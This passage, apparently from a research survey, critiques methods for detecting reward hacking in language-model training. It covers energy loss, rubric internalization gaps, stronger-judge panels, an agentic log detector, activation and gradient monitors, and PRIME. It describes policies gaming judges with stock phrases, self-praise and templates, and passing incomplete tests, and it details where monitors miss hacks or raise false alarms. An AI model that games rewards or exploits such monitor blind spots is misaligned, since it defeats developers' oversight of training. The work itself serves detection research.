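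The bound doesn't fit the hacked responses well either. Raising energy loss lowers the squared term only for prompts whose energy loss is below average, and hacked responses are supposed to have unusually high energy loss. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the bound rises with energy loss above the threshold $-\alpha$, and they leave the effect on relevance there as an open question. That threshold is the average, so the open question covers the responses a monitor most needs to flag.

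The paper proves a second bound, in which the average squared L1 norm of the output replaces the variance of energy loss. This bound does fall when the output norm falls. But the proof gets it by loosening a tighter bound, which depends on the variance of the output norm. If every output norm drops by the same amount, that variance doesn't change, so only the looser bound falls.

The inequality also can't hold for every positive $\sigma$. If every prompt had the same energy loss, setting $\sigma$ to 0.1 would give a bound of about −1.4 nats, but mutual information cannot be negative. The error is in the second step of the proof, which assumes a probability density can't exceed 1. If the claim is only that the inequality holds when $\sigma$ is large enough, it is true for any model with finite mutual information, whatever its energy loss.

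Even if the bound were valid, lowering it would not necessarily lower the mutual information. If the mutual information is 12 nats, an upper bound can fall from 50 nats to 30 without changing it. Miao and colleagues therefore also measured relevance directly, using perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder for a model to predict. They scored each response by the fraction by which its perplexity falls when the model is given the prompt. An answer with a perplexity of 20 by itself and 5 after the prompt scores 0.75, while a stock refusal that goes from 6 to 5 scores only 0.17. In the three models they tested, responses with excessive energy loss tended to score lower. This is better evidence than the theorem for a link between energy loss and relevance, but it is a correlation, and they don't report its strength.

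Reward hacking can also leave responses relevant to the prompt. One of the paper's examples of a hacked summary copies long passages from the original post, so it depends heavily on the prompt. Flattery that repeats the user's opinions also depends on the prompt. Conversely, a policy that learns to give the same short refusal to every dangerous request has made its responses less dependent on the prompt, but the developer may want that.

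### How much is excessive?

Because energy loss rose in every PPO run, an alarm needs a threshold that separates an excessive increase from a normal one. Miao and colleagues do not give one. They say only, in their definition, that an "excessive increase" indicates reward hacking and, in a summary for general readers, that the increase is often a warning when it becomes "too large". If "excessive" means as large as the increase in hacked responses, the claim is true by definition and useless to a developer without labels.

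If a signal rises throughout training, the rise alone doesn't show when quality peaks. Suppose energy loss rises by one unit every 100 steps in two runs, but quality peaks at step 300 in the first and step 900 in the second. A threshold of three units would stop the first run at its peak but the second 600 steps too early. Raising the threshold to nine units would correct the second run but stop the first 600 steps too late. Energy loss would be more useful than a step count only if it rose faster in runs that peak earlier, or sped up around the peak.

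Setting the threshold on individual responses might help, because hacked responses seem to have higher energy loss. But its usefulness depends on how much the normal and hacked distributions overlap. Miao and colleagues plot both as histograms but don't report an AUROC, a measure of overlap or an error rate. Energy loss could be a poor detector even if the histograms look clearly different. For example, if both distributions were Gaussian with the same spread and their means were 1.5 standard deviations apart, the AUROC would be 0.86. But a threshold that flagged 5% of normal responses would catch only 44% of hacked ones, and if one response in ten were hacked, about half the flagged responses would be normal.

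*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) does report such error rates. It evaluated a probe and a language model judge on records of AI agents at work, using somewhat different test sets. Both had an AUROC of about 0.95, but at a 5% false-alarm rate, the probe caught 83% of the hacked cases and the judge 71%. Comparable figures for energy loss would show how well it works as an alarm.

A developer could set the threshold from the starting policy's responses, which are available before training. But normal responses also gain energy loss during training. A threshold that flags the top 5% of the starting policy's responses would flag 26% of normal ones after their distribution had shifted upward by one standard deviation. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* also uses the policy's hidden states, but as an input to the reward model. Unlike a fixed energy-loss threshold, its method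 adjusts to changes in the policy by updating part of the reward model at every training step.

There is also no good reason to expect one threshold to work for several models. The L1 norm sums the absolute values of a vector's coordinates, so it depends on their number and typical size. Two models can write equally good responses with hidden states on different scales. Dividing the energy loss by its standard deviation across the starting policy's responses would put the models on a common scale, but hacked responses might still begin at a different value for each model. Miao and colleagues do not test whether a threshold chosen on one model works on another.

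### Later work and the survey's account

No independent group appears to have published a replication or detailed critique of the energy-loss result. Later in 2025, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, which has the same first author, proposed a detector with an explicit cutoff. It measures how far each response is from the starting policy's responses in InfoRM's latent space, and flags the response if its p-value is below a threshold such as 0.01. That cutoff is easier to apply to another model, but the detector requires a special reward model, which energy loss does not.

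In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues identify excessive variation in the norms of a reward model's hidden states as the main source of overoptimization. They use "overoptimization" to mean a reward model's failure to generalize to unseen inputs, so their finding doesn't confirm that the policy's norms indicate a drop in quality.

In their 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues describe the energy-loss result more strongly than the original paper supports. They write that the norm "drops precipitously" as reward hacking occurs, whereas Miao and colleagues describe a gradual rise in energy loss throughout training. They also call energy loss a reliable signal that the policy has discarded the user's input, although neither paper reports how often the signal is right. They are more careful in their table of detection methods, where they limit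 the signal's scope to policies that ignore their input. They also recommend energy loss for continuous monitoring because it takes little compute, but a developer who plots it during a run still has no tested rule for when to stop.

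## The policy's own log-probabilities against a panel of stronger judges

Mahmoud and colleagues compute the self-internalization gap from the policy's log-probabilities. The gap tends to peak near the point where measured quality peaks, so unlike energy loss, it suggests a particular step at which to stop training. They developed it for rubric-based reinforcement learning, in which a language model with a checklist replaces a trained reward model.

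### Rewards from a checklist

Each training prompt comes with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer. A language model, here called the training judge, reads the policy's answer and decides which criteria it meets. If every criterion describes something desirable, the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k w_k},$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds it met and 0 otherwise. Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives 5 points for naming the injury, 3 for stating the usual age range and 2 for advising a visit to a doctor. An answer that does the first and last earns 0.7.

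Unlike a trained reward model, a rubric needs no comparison data, keeps the reward between 0 and 1, and lets a developer see which criteria produced it. But the policy can still earn undeserved rewards, either because the judge credits criteria that the answer does not meet or because the answer meets every criterion while getting worse in ways the rubric leaves out. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, add that the criteria stay the same at every step and that many of them, such as "well-organized", recur across prompts. A policy that opens every answer with a bulleted summary can earn credit for that criterion on every prompt that includes it.

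Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on medical and science questions, in each field once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Their reference panel was GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92% of both. Every 25 steps, the panel scored the policy's answers to 300 held-out prompts with the same rubrics, so any difference between the training reward and the panel reward came from the judges.

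With the weak judge, training reward rose sharply while panel reward leveled off. The three panel members also unanimously rejected a growing share of the criteria that the training judge had credited for the first time since the previous checkpoint, from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, this share stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

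### The policy with and without the rubric

To compute the self-internalization gap at a checkpoint, a developer puts the rubric in the policy's instructions and samples answers. The developer then compares the log-probability that the policy assigns to each answer with the rubric in view and without it:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\Big[\ell(o_{ij}\mid x_i) - \ell(o_{ij}\mid x_i, C_i)\Big].$$

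Here $x_i$ is a prompt, $C_i$ is its rubric, $o_{ij}$ is one of the $K$ answers written with access to the rubric, and $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. Mahmoud and colleagues used 300 prompts and ten answers for each. If $\ell$ is −0.5 for an answer with the rubric and −0.9 without it, the answer contributes −0.4 to the gap, so a typical token is about two thirds as likely without the rubric. The gap is normally negative, so a rise toward zero means it is narrowing.

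The policy writes much better answers when it can see the rubric. In medicine, even the starting policy had a panel reward of 0.75 with the rubric and 0.25 without it. If training teaches the policy to include the same content unprompted, those better answers become more likely without the rubric, and the log-probability gap closes. If the policy instead learns phrases that fool the training judge, probability moves to other answers, and the gap stops closing or widens again. Apart from the averaging over tokens, $-\Delta$ is a KL divergence. But it compares the policy with itself, with and without the rubric, so it doesn't have to grow as the policy moves away from its starting point.

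The gap could also close because training made the answers written with the rubric worse. The researchers checked this in both weak-judge runs and found that the panel reward for those answers stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science. Growing length does not explain the pattern either. In the medical runs, answers became 4.1 times as long with the weak judge and 2.8 times as long with the strong judge, but the gap stopped closing only with the weak judge.

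A habit that the policy shows both with and without the rubric may be harder to detect. If the policy learns to end every answer with the same offer of further help, the two log-probabilities for that sentence are nearly equal, and the extra tokens pull the average difference toward zero. The gap could shrink slightly without any improvement. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test the measure on an exploit planted for this purpose.

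### Where the gap would have stopped training

In both weak-judge runs, the gap and panel reward peaked in the middle of training, within 100 steps of each other. The training reward peaked at or just before the final checkpoint, so it gave no reason to stop earlier. In the strong-judge runs, the gap kept closing until the end, and panel reward also peaked near the end. These runs provide the healthy comparison that the energy-loss study lacked, and the gap raised no clear false alarm on them.

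The researchers repeated the weak-judge medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The gap peaked at the same checkpoint as panel reward for the 7-billion-parameter policy (step 250) and the 14-billion-parameter one (step 200). For the 32-billion-parameter policy, the gap peaked at step 325 but panel reward kept rising to its peak at step 400, the last step of the run, so the gap's peak was a false alarm. Even so, across the three sizes, choosing the checkpoint where the gap peaked lost at most 0.13% of panel reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for the checkpoint with the highest training reward.

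The table shows how much quality the 7-billion-parameter policy could gain or lose. HealthBench is a set of medical conversations. Physicians wrote its rubrics, and GPT-4.1 applied them here.

| Step | Panel reward, weak judge | HealthBench, weak judge | HealthBench, strong judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.246 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 200 | 0.365 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 250 | 0.379 | 0.291 | 0.307 |
| 350 | 0.379 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
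| 450 | 0.360 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

Stopping the weak-judge run at step 250 would have given a HealthBench score of 0.291 instead of 0.277. That is a modest improvement, since even the policy at step 450 was far better than the starting one. The paper reports that the loss between the HealthBench peak and step 450 was 25% of the earlier gain, but its own scores give 19%. Panel reward was almost the same at steps 250 and 350, so its peak can be located only to within about 100 steps.

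These comparisons use the highest point of each curve, which a developer can identify only after the curve has turned. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test a rule for how long to wait before treating a dip as the end of improvement, so their results support using the gap to choose among saved checkpoints more than to halt a run in progress. They also trained only one run per configuration, so their confidence intervals reflect the choice of evaluation prompts but not chance differences between training runs.

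### When the rubric leaves something out

The strong-judge medical run looks healthy by the panel's rubric scores. The panel members preferred the final policy on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but they preferred the starting policy on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, the final policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. The rubrics help explain this, because 90.2% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 8.6% for being correct or avoiding undesirable content.

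The self-internalization gap did not reveal this decline and kept closing throughout the run. This is consistent with its design, since it measures progress toward the answers the policy writes when told to follow the rubric, and those answers can also contain faults that the rubric ignores. The gap's high correlation with panel reward does not address this problem because both depend on the same rubrics. A developer could check for such faults by having judges rate those answers without the rubric, but the researchers report only rubric scores for them.

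The percentages are weaker evidence that quality fell than they appear. The same three models made both comparisons, and no human raters settled the disagreement. In the comparison without the rubric, the judges also had instructions to pay special attention to false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. This standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it counts against a policy that has learned to write longer answers with more claims. On HealthBench questions, the judges without a rubric rated the trained policy only slightly below the starting one overall (4.41 against 4.64), while it scored clearly higher on the physicians' rubrics.

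### Asking a stronger judge during training

A developer can also have a stronger judge score a sample of answers during training, using it much like a held-out reward model. Yang and colleagues trained policies with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and, every 20 steps, scored a sample of answers with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a reference judge from a different company. The stronger judge costs at least 20 times as much per token, which makes it too expensive for scoring every answer but affordable for occasional checks.

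An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained on medical questions and tested on the hard part of HealthBench, whose prompts and rubrics did not appear in training. The score given by the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The gap between the two scores grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

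Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in either judge can't explain this pattern, because it would shift a whole curve up or down without changing its direction. They acknowledge that the argument fails if the stronger judge's errors change as the policy changes. For example, if that judge gives lower scores to a harmless layout that becomes more common during training, its scores will fall even if the content is just as good. They also found that answers from late in training consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, which supports their view that the decline was real.

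The stronger judge's score is more useful than the difference between the two scores. Yang and colleagues also trained policies with rubric dropout, which randomly omits some criteria from the reward at each step, and with a method that gives more weight to the criteria that best separate the sampled answers. In the medical runs with the 8-billion-parameter model, ranking these two policies and the ordinary one from smallest difference to largest would have ordered them from worst to best by the stronger judge's score. The reweighted policy had a difference of 40.2 points and a score of 27.0%, the ordinary policy had 40.3 points and 28.2%, and the policy trained with about 40% of the criteria dropped had 41.3 points and 28.5%.

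A more specific measure, which the researchers call overclaim, is the share of all criteria that the training judge accepts and the stronger judge rejects. At step 600 of the ordinary medical run, overclaim was 41.5%. The opposite error, in which the training judge rejects a criterion that the stronger judge accepts, was only 2.5%. Nearly all of the training judge's errors therefore favored the policy, as one would expect if training selects for such errors. But overclaim can fall without the policy improving. Dropping about 60% of the criteria reduced overclaim from 40.4% to 37.8%, averaged over the late part of training, but the stronger judge's score also fell slightly.

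Judges from different companies can still share errors. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 decisions per field. They measured agreement by macro-F1, which combines accuracy on met and unmet criteria and has a maximum of 100. The panel members scored between 79 and 81, the strong training judge about 80 and the weak one about 75. By this test, the panel was no closer to the experts than the strong judge it was meant to check.

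The weak judge wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as the strong judge, but the mix of errors was nearly the same. The most common error was accepting an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. The researchers count an error only when all three panel members reject the criterion, so their figures leave out any error that the panel shares with the training judge.

### Planted biases and an automated detector

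Wang and colleagues' CHERRL environment has a planted bias, so the researchers know which exploit to look for. They tested the Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA), a language model with tools for reading and analyzing training logs, on the six runs in which the policy exploited the bias. RHDA receives the prompts, answers, rubrics and visible rewards at each step, but not the clean reward or any information about the planted bias.

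RHDA first compares early and late answers and proposes a shortcut that the policy may have learned, such as a recurring closing phrase. It counts how often the shortcut appears at several steps, then samples more densely where the count starts to rise. After checking high-scoring answers, it reports an onset step with its evidence, or ends without an alert if the evidence doesn't support any proposed shortcut. An average run costs about five cents.

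The table compares RHDA with Claude Code, a general coding agent, both running on the same language model (Qwen3.5-plus). The range covers the onsets Wang and colleagues obtained with their twelve pairs of thresholds.

| Planted bias and task | Reference onset (range) | RHDA | General coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise, instruction following | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 490 |
| Certain words, instruction following | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 220 |
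| Fixed layout, instruction following | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 341 |
| Certain words, medical | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 96 |
| Friendly tone, medical | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 91 |
| Self-praise, medical | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 474 |

RHDA's estimates were 20 steps from the reference onset on average, compared with 33 for the general agent. Four of RHDA's six estimates fell within the range, including the layout estimate, which came 82 steps after the reference onset. The other two were five and six steps too early. A simpler monitor, which read three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and had no tools, missed three of the six runs.

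RHDA was better at locating the onset than at explaining it. In the medical self-praise run, a version using a different model came within one step of the onset but labeled the exploit as a formatting template. In the medical run that rewarded phrases such as "feel free", the main version reported that answers were getting longer, although it cited the phrase as evidence. A developer who corrected the reward based on either label might leave the real exploit in place.

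The reference onset also marks when the exploit spreads, not when quality peaks. Because the planted bonus is 0.5, the average difference between the biased and clean rewards is half the share of answers with the planted feature, so the thresholds of 0.08 to 0.12 correspond to 16% to 24% of answers. The other condition counts the feature among high-scoring answers. Neither condition requires the clean reward to have stopped rising. RHDA's accuracy therefore shows that it can detect when the exploit spread, which may be before or after answers begin to get worse.

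RHDA also worked in hindsight, with access to the whole log, including late answers in which the exploit was obvious. The results therefore don't show how much warning it could give during training. When the researchers limited its tool calls, it sometimes placed the onset near the end of the log. In one development trial with another model, the agent compared mainly the first and last checkpoints and reported an onset at step 631 instead of 116. A live monitor at step 116 would not have had the later answers, and Wang and colleagues did not test one.

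The paper also reports no detector results for the two runs in which the policy never exploited the planted bias, so RHDA has no measured false-alarm rate on clean runs. A detector that reported an exploit in every log would have missed no exploits in the six test runs. Results from the other agents tested show that early false alarms are a real risk. Claude Code with Claude Opus placed the onset of the layout exploit 180 steps before the start of the reference range. Claude Code with Claude Haiku placed the medical self-praise exploit 302 steps too early and attributed it to growing length.

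## Activations and gradients in tasks with planted or checkable exploits

Running a program on enough tests usually shows whether it solves a coding problem, while judges can disagree about whether a medical answer has improved. Researchers can therefore label individual responses to coding and reasoning tasks as honest or cheating with less dispute. These labels let them test signals from inside the policy, such as its activations and gradients, more precisely.

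### How a program exposes a cheat

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) used two sets of tests. They rewarded a policy for passing an incomplete set with three known loopholes, and used a complete set as the gold reward. They count a solution as a hack if it passes at least 80% of the incomplete tests but less than 10% of the complete ones. A solution that passes 90% of the incomplete tests and 50% of the complete ones counts as honest but narrow.

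Another approach is to plant a loophole and then change it. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, hid the correct answer in the prompt, then replaced it with a wrong one. If the model solved the problem only with the correct hint, they labeled its response a hack. This test shows whether the model's success depends on the hint, but it can mislabel a response, because a model might solve the problem without using the correct hint and then be misled by the wrong one.

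### Monitoring activations while the model writes

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, built a monitor that scores a response from the activations behind each token. They fine-tuned two versions of each model. The hack version learned from School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of responses that exploit weaknesses in how ordinary tasks are scored, and the control version learned from ordinary instructions. The method has four steps:

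1. Record the activations of both versions in the last four layers, token by token.
2. For each layer, train a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large set.
3. Compress these features further and train a linear classifier to tell which version produced them.
4. For a new response, average the classifier's probabilities over the tokens and then over the four layers, and flag the response if the result is at least 0.5.

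If the four layers average 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, for example, the score is 0.55 and the monitor flags the response.

The researchers then tested the monitor on models it had not been trained on. Hacking examples made up 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% of these models' fine-tuning data. The monitor's average score rose fairly steadily with the share of hacking examples for Falcon3-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, but leveled off at higher shares for Qwen2.5-7B.

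They also compared the monitor's decisions with GPT-4o's labels for the same answers, so this test relies on a language model judge. The table gives the F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1.

| Share of hacking examples | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (control) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
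| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% (hack) | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

These scores are hard to interpret because Wilhelm and colleagues don't report how many answers GPT-4o labeled as hacks. If it labeled 92.5% of the Llama hack model's answers as hacks, a monitor that flagged every answer would also score 0.961. For Falcon and Qwen, flagging every answer would match the reported scores if the shares were about 82% and 65%. The perfect scores for the control models are also ambiguous. If GPT-4o found no hacks in their answers, the usual F1 score is undefined, so the 1.000 must reflect some convention. It may mean that the monitor raised no false alarms on these models, but they had never been trained on a flawed reward.

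The classifier learned to distinguish two fine-tuned models, which is not quite the same as distinguishing hacked from honest responses. It could rely on any trace the hacking dataset left in the model, including its writing style, and that trace would also grow with the share of hacking examples. A control model fine-tuned on honest answers to the same prompts would help show whether the classifier detects hacking or only traces of the dataset.

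The experiment also compares finished models, so it can't show whether the score would rise before or after quality peaks in a training run. When the models reasoned before answering, Llama's score was high early in the response and then fell, while Qwen's rose toward the end. A monitor that stopped suspicious responses early would therefore work better on Llama. Asking for reasoning also raised the score of some models trained on 5% or 10% hacking examples, but not of the controls, so a developer comparing checkpoints would have to keep the response format the same.

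### Gradient fingerprints

A developer can compute the gradient that would make any given response more likely. Wang and colleagues' method, GRIFT, assumes that these gradients point in different directions for hacked and honest responses, even when the written reasoning looks equally plausible.

A full gradient has billions of entries, so GRIFT selects the five layers that change the model's hidden states most. It adds a small set of trainable weights to each and computes the gradient only for those weights. It then compresses the gradient to 1,024 numbers with a random projection and scales the result to length 1, which gives the response's fingerprint.

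An algorithm called K-means splits the fingerprints into two clusters. Someone then reads the 16 responses nearest the center of each cluster and labels them. In the experiments, GPT-5.3 played this role, without being told what the loophole was. The cluster with more honest responses becomes the honest cluster, and the other becomes the hacking cluster. Each response gets the score

$$S = \frac{e^{-d_{\text{hack}}}}{e^{-d_{\text{hack}}} + e^{-d_{\text{honest}}}},$$

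where each $d$ is the squared distance from its fingerprint to the center of a cluster. With distances of 0.4 to the hacking cluster and 1.2 to the honest one, the score is 0.69.

The GRIFT experiments used small Qwen models at several checkpoints. The math and coding prompts contained hidden hints. The third task, AR-LSAT, consists of multiple-choice logic questions, so a model can earn the reward by guessing. A correct answer on AR-LSAT counted as a hack if GPT-5 judged its reasoning unsound.

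GRIFT was compared with two methods that need no labeled examples. One asks a larger language model to read the reasoning and decide whether it shows a hack. The other, TRACE, cuts the reasoning off at several points and forces an answer each time. If the model earns the reward after very little reasoning, it may be using a shortcut. On logic questions, GRIFT had an F1 score of about 80%, compared with 60% for TRACE and 40% for the larger model. On code, the scores were about 80%, 60% and 10%. In the early steps of the math run, TRACE reached at most 53% and the larger model 43%, while GRIFT scored 77% at step 5.

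To check whether gradients were necessary, the researchers also tried detecting hacks in the math run from text embeddings and hidden states.

| Step | GRIFT | Clusters of hidden states | Clusters of text embeddings | Trained classifier on hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| 15 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

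The gradients added information, and the classifier on hidden states did poorly even though it was trained on labels. This makes it less likely that a simple classifier on activations would work for every exploit. At step 20, 92% of responses were hacks, and all three clustering methods failed. K-means tends to form groups of similar size, so it splits the large group of hacks instead of separating the few honest responses from it. On the logic questions, the fingerprints later formed three groups, which also reduced accuracy.

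The F1 scores leave some doubt about how good the detector is, because the paper doesn't say whether they measure detection of hacks or of honest responses. In one group of logic responses, 226 were hacks and 32 were honest. Labeling every response a hack would give an F1 of 0.93 for detecting hacks, while labeling every response honest would give 0.22 for detecting honest responses. GRIFT's score of about 0.8 would therefore be unimpressive if it measures detection of hacks, but good if it measures detection of honest responses.

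The make-up of the clusters is more informative. In the math run at step 5, 36% of the responses in the hacking cluster were honest according to the hint test, and would have been false alarms. On code, about 9% of that cluster was honest, but hacks made up 41% to 45% of the honest cluster, and GRIFT would have missed them. GPT-5.3 had read 16 responses from the honest cluster and judged nearly all of them honest.

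GRIFT would also give false alarms in a run without hacking. K-means always produces two clusters, and the labeling rule labels one as the hacking cluster even if almost all the responses in both are honest. A developer could avoid this by requiring a minimum share of hacks among the 16 labeled responses. The researchers did not test GRIFT on a run without hacking, so its false-alarm rate there has not been measured.

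For deciding when to stop training, the 32 labels might be more useful without the fingerprints. If someone labeled 32 randomly chosen responses at each checkpoint, they could estimate the share of hacks with a standard error of at most 9 percentage points. The fingerprints are more useful for finding individual hacks, for example to remove them from training data. When the researchers used GRIFT to select math responses, 88% of them passed the hint test, compared with 71% for TRACE.

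### PRIME and the steps before hacking

Beigi and colleagues use the name PRIME for an ability that a policy may learn before it starts cheating often. The ability consists of judging whether a solution is correct, predicting whether the evaluator will accept it, and explaining how a wrong solution could pass.

To measure it, they show each checkpoint the same solutions, all known to pass the incomplete tests and fail the complete ones, and ask three questions, one about each part. They call these questions direct probes, but the questions are prompts, not classifiers trained on activations. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate the replies from 0 to 5. The PRIME score is the share of solutions for which all three replies earn at least 4. In an audit, human annotators agreed with the combined ratings on whether a reply reached 4 in 92% of cases.

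In the main experiment, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model was trained on programming problems. Its pass rate on the incomplete tests rose to 0.86, while its pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 and then fell to 0.12. The table shows the order of events. Beigi and colleagues date the start of sustained hacking to the first of two consecutive evaluations in which at least 25% of solutions were hacks.

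| Event | Approximate step |
|---|---|
| Judging correctness passes 0.25 | 27 |
| Predicting the evaluator passes 0.25 | 47 |
| Gold pass rate peaks | 100 |
| Explaining the exploit passes 0.25 | 103 |
| PRIME score passes 0.35 | 124 |
| Sustained hacking begins | 164 |

The PRIME score gives about 40 steps of warning before sustained hacking, but it crosses its threshold about 24 steps after the gold pass rate peaks. Quality starts to fall before outright hacks take over because solutions that pass the incomplete tests but only some of the complete tests become more common first.

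An earlier alarm is possible but would often be false. The policy passes the threshold for judging correctness more than 70 steps before the gold peak, and the threshold for predicting the evaluator more than 50 steps before it. Both abilities also help with honest programming, so a policy could develop them in a healthy run. The ability to explain the exploit emerges closest to the peak and is more specific to cheating.

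The PRIME score does contain information that the current hack rate lacks. Beigi and colleagues examined 200 checkpoints from before sustained hacking began. Among those with a hack rate below 5%, the average hack rate 20 steps later was 5% for checkpoints with low PRIME scores and 37% for those with high scores. Sustained hacking began within about 20 steps after a score of 0.55, within about 40 steps after 0.35, and more than 60 steps after 0.15.

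They don't report the error of these forecasts on runs that weren't used to find the pattern. They call the 0.35 threshold descriptive and say that nearby thresholds give the same order of events. But the 40-step lead comes from averaged curves, so it doesn't show how much the warning time varies between runs.

*SimHack* does report a forecast error, but for a different problem, which is predicting the onset of hacking for a training recipe before the run begins. Onset is the step when at least half of responses are hacks. The simulator tracks each prompt's probability of producing a correct, hacked or other response, and uses earlier runs to estimate how training changes these probabilities. After fitting it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the researchers tested it on eight new recipes for a 4-billion-parameter model. Its error for the median onset was 11.3%, compared with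 23.5% for an estimate from five actual runs of the same recipe. For an onset at step 164, an 11.3% error would be about 19 steps. But the median doesn't predict when hacking will start in a particular run, and fitting the simulator to those earlier runs requires a detector that can already recognize the hacks.

### When the score stays high

The PRIME score can stay high while the policy improves. At around step 180, when the score was about 0.74 and the hack rate 0.40, Beigi and colleagues copied the policy and continued training one copy with the complete tests as its reward. Within 20 steps, that copy's hack rate fell to 0.06, and honest solutions became more common. Its PRIME score stayed at about 0.73, so an alarm set at 0.35 would have kept firing throughout the recovery.

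The score may still have reflected a real risk. After 80 steps of training on the complete tests, switching back to the incomplete ones brought back sustained hacking in 22 steps, compared with 164 originally. The score can therefore help a developer judge whether a policy could soon start cheating, but it would mislead one looking for the checkpoint with the best answers.

The score also doesn't reliably rank models by how much they cheat. Among models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that received the same training, Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest score (0.82) but a lower hack rate than the other instruction-tuned models.

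Beigi and colleagues also looked for the three abilities in the policy's activations. For each ability, they computed a direction by subtracting the average activation on low-rated examples from the average on high-rated ones. Projecting new activations onto these directions separated high from low ratings with an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.90. Removing all three directions lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points and barely changed coding accuracy when no evaluator was involved. This suggests that the directions contribute to the hacking rather than only correlating with it.

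By this measure, the three abilities appeared at steps 22, 43 and 96, slightly before the corresponding answers to the questions. But the researchers computed the directions from a checkpoint at step 200, well after hacking had become common, so a developer monitoring a first run would not have them by step 96. A developer could compute them from an earlier run, and they still worked fairly well on exploits left out of the fitting (AUROC from 0.81 to 0.86). Whether they would give the same warning in a separate run is untested.

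### What each method needs beforehand

Unlike KL divergence, ensemble disagreement and energy loss, these methods all need some form of labels. Wilhelm and colleagues' monitor needs examples of hacking and a model fine-tuned on them. The PRIME questions need solutions known to fool the evaluator, so someone must already have a better evaluator for at least some problems. The PRIME directions also need a checkpoint that has learned to reason about exploits.

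GRIFT needs the least preparation because it forms its clusters without labels and nobody has to know the loophole in advance. But someone has to recognize hacks among the responses nearest the cluster centers. The experiments repeated this labeling at every checkpoint tested, using 32 labels each time, so a developer checking 20 checkpoints would need 640. Gao and colleagues estimated that detecting small changes in human preference takes far more, about 2,500 comparisons per checkpoint, though each GRIFT label may take more careful reading.

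TRACE needs no hacking examples or human labels, but it needs a reward that can be computed from the final answer alone. It is hard to apply to a summary or a piece of advice, which has no final answer to extract from a shortened chain of reasoning.

### From discrete exploits to gradual overoptimization

Exploits in these experiments are mostly discrete. A response either depends on the hidden answer or does not, and a hacked program passes one set of tests but fails the other. A policy trained against a learned reward model may instead become slightly wordier with every update, so there may be no separate group of hacked answers to cluster and no single mechanism for the policy to explain.

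Beigi and colleagues make this distinction themselves, using "overoptimization" for the process by which training pushes a policy toward high-reward answers and "PRIME" for an ability the policy acquires along the way. They warn that PRIME may take a different form with evaluators that do not run code. A policy could plausibly drift toward long answers without ever being able to describe the reward model's bias toward length.

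No published study appears to have tested any of the three methods on a policy trained against a learned reward model, with a gold reward model as the reference. Such a test would require some changes to the methods. For example, the PRIME questions are about whether an evaluator would accept a solution, but a reward model only gives a higher or lower score. GRIFT could be applied without changes, but if every answer in a run got a little worse, its clusters might separate topics or styles instead of good and bad answers.

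The results on logic questions are the most encouraging for transfer, because the model could earn undeserved rewards there without a planted hint. GRIFT still separated responses whose reasoning GPT-5 labeled sound from those it labeled unsound. But each answer was either right or wrong, and the reward did not rise gradually with some feature of the writing.

Activations also contain relevant information when the reward is a learned model. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* compared the policy's hidden states for pairs of responses. Responses with the same human preference label had more similar hidden states than those with different labels, especially in deep layers. Responses with similar hidden states also tended to get similar reward scores. Activations therefore reflect both human preferences and reward model scores, and a monitor for overoptimization would have to pick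 out the cases in which the two disagree.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), also by Beigi and colleagues, trains a policy to find exploits in a fixed reward model while a second network learns to recognize them from the reward model's internal vectors. The second network doesn't need a list of known exploits, but it can learn only from those the policy finds.

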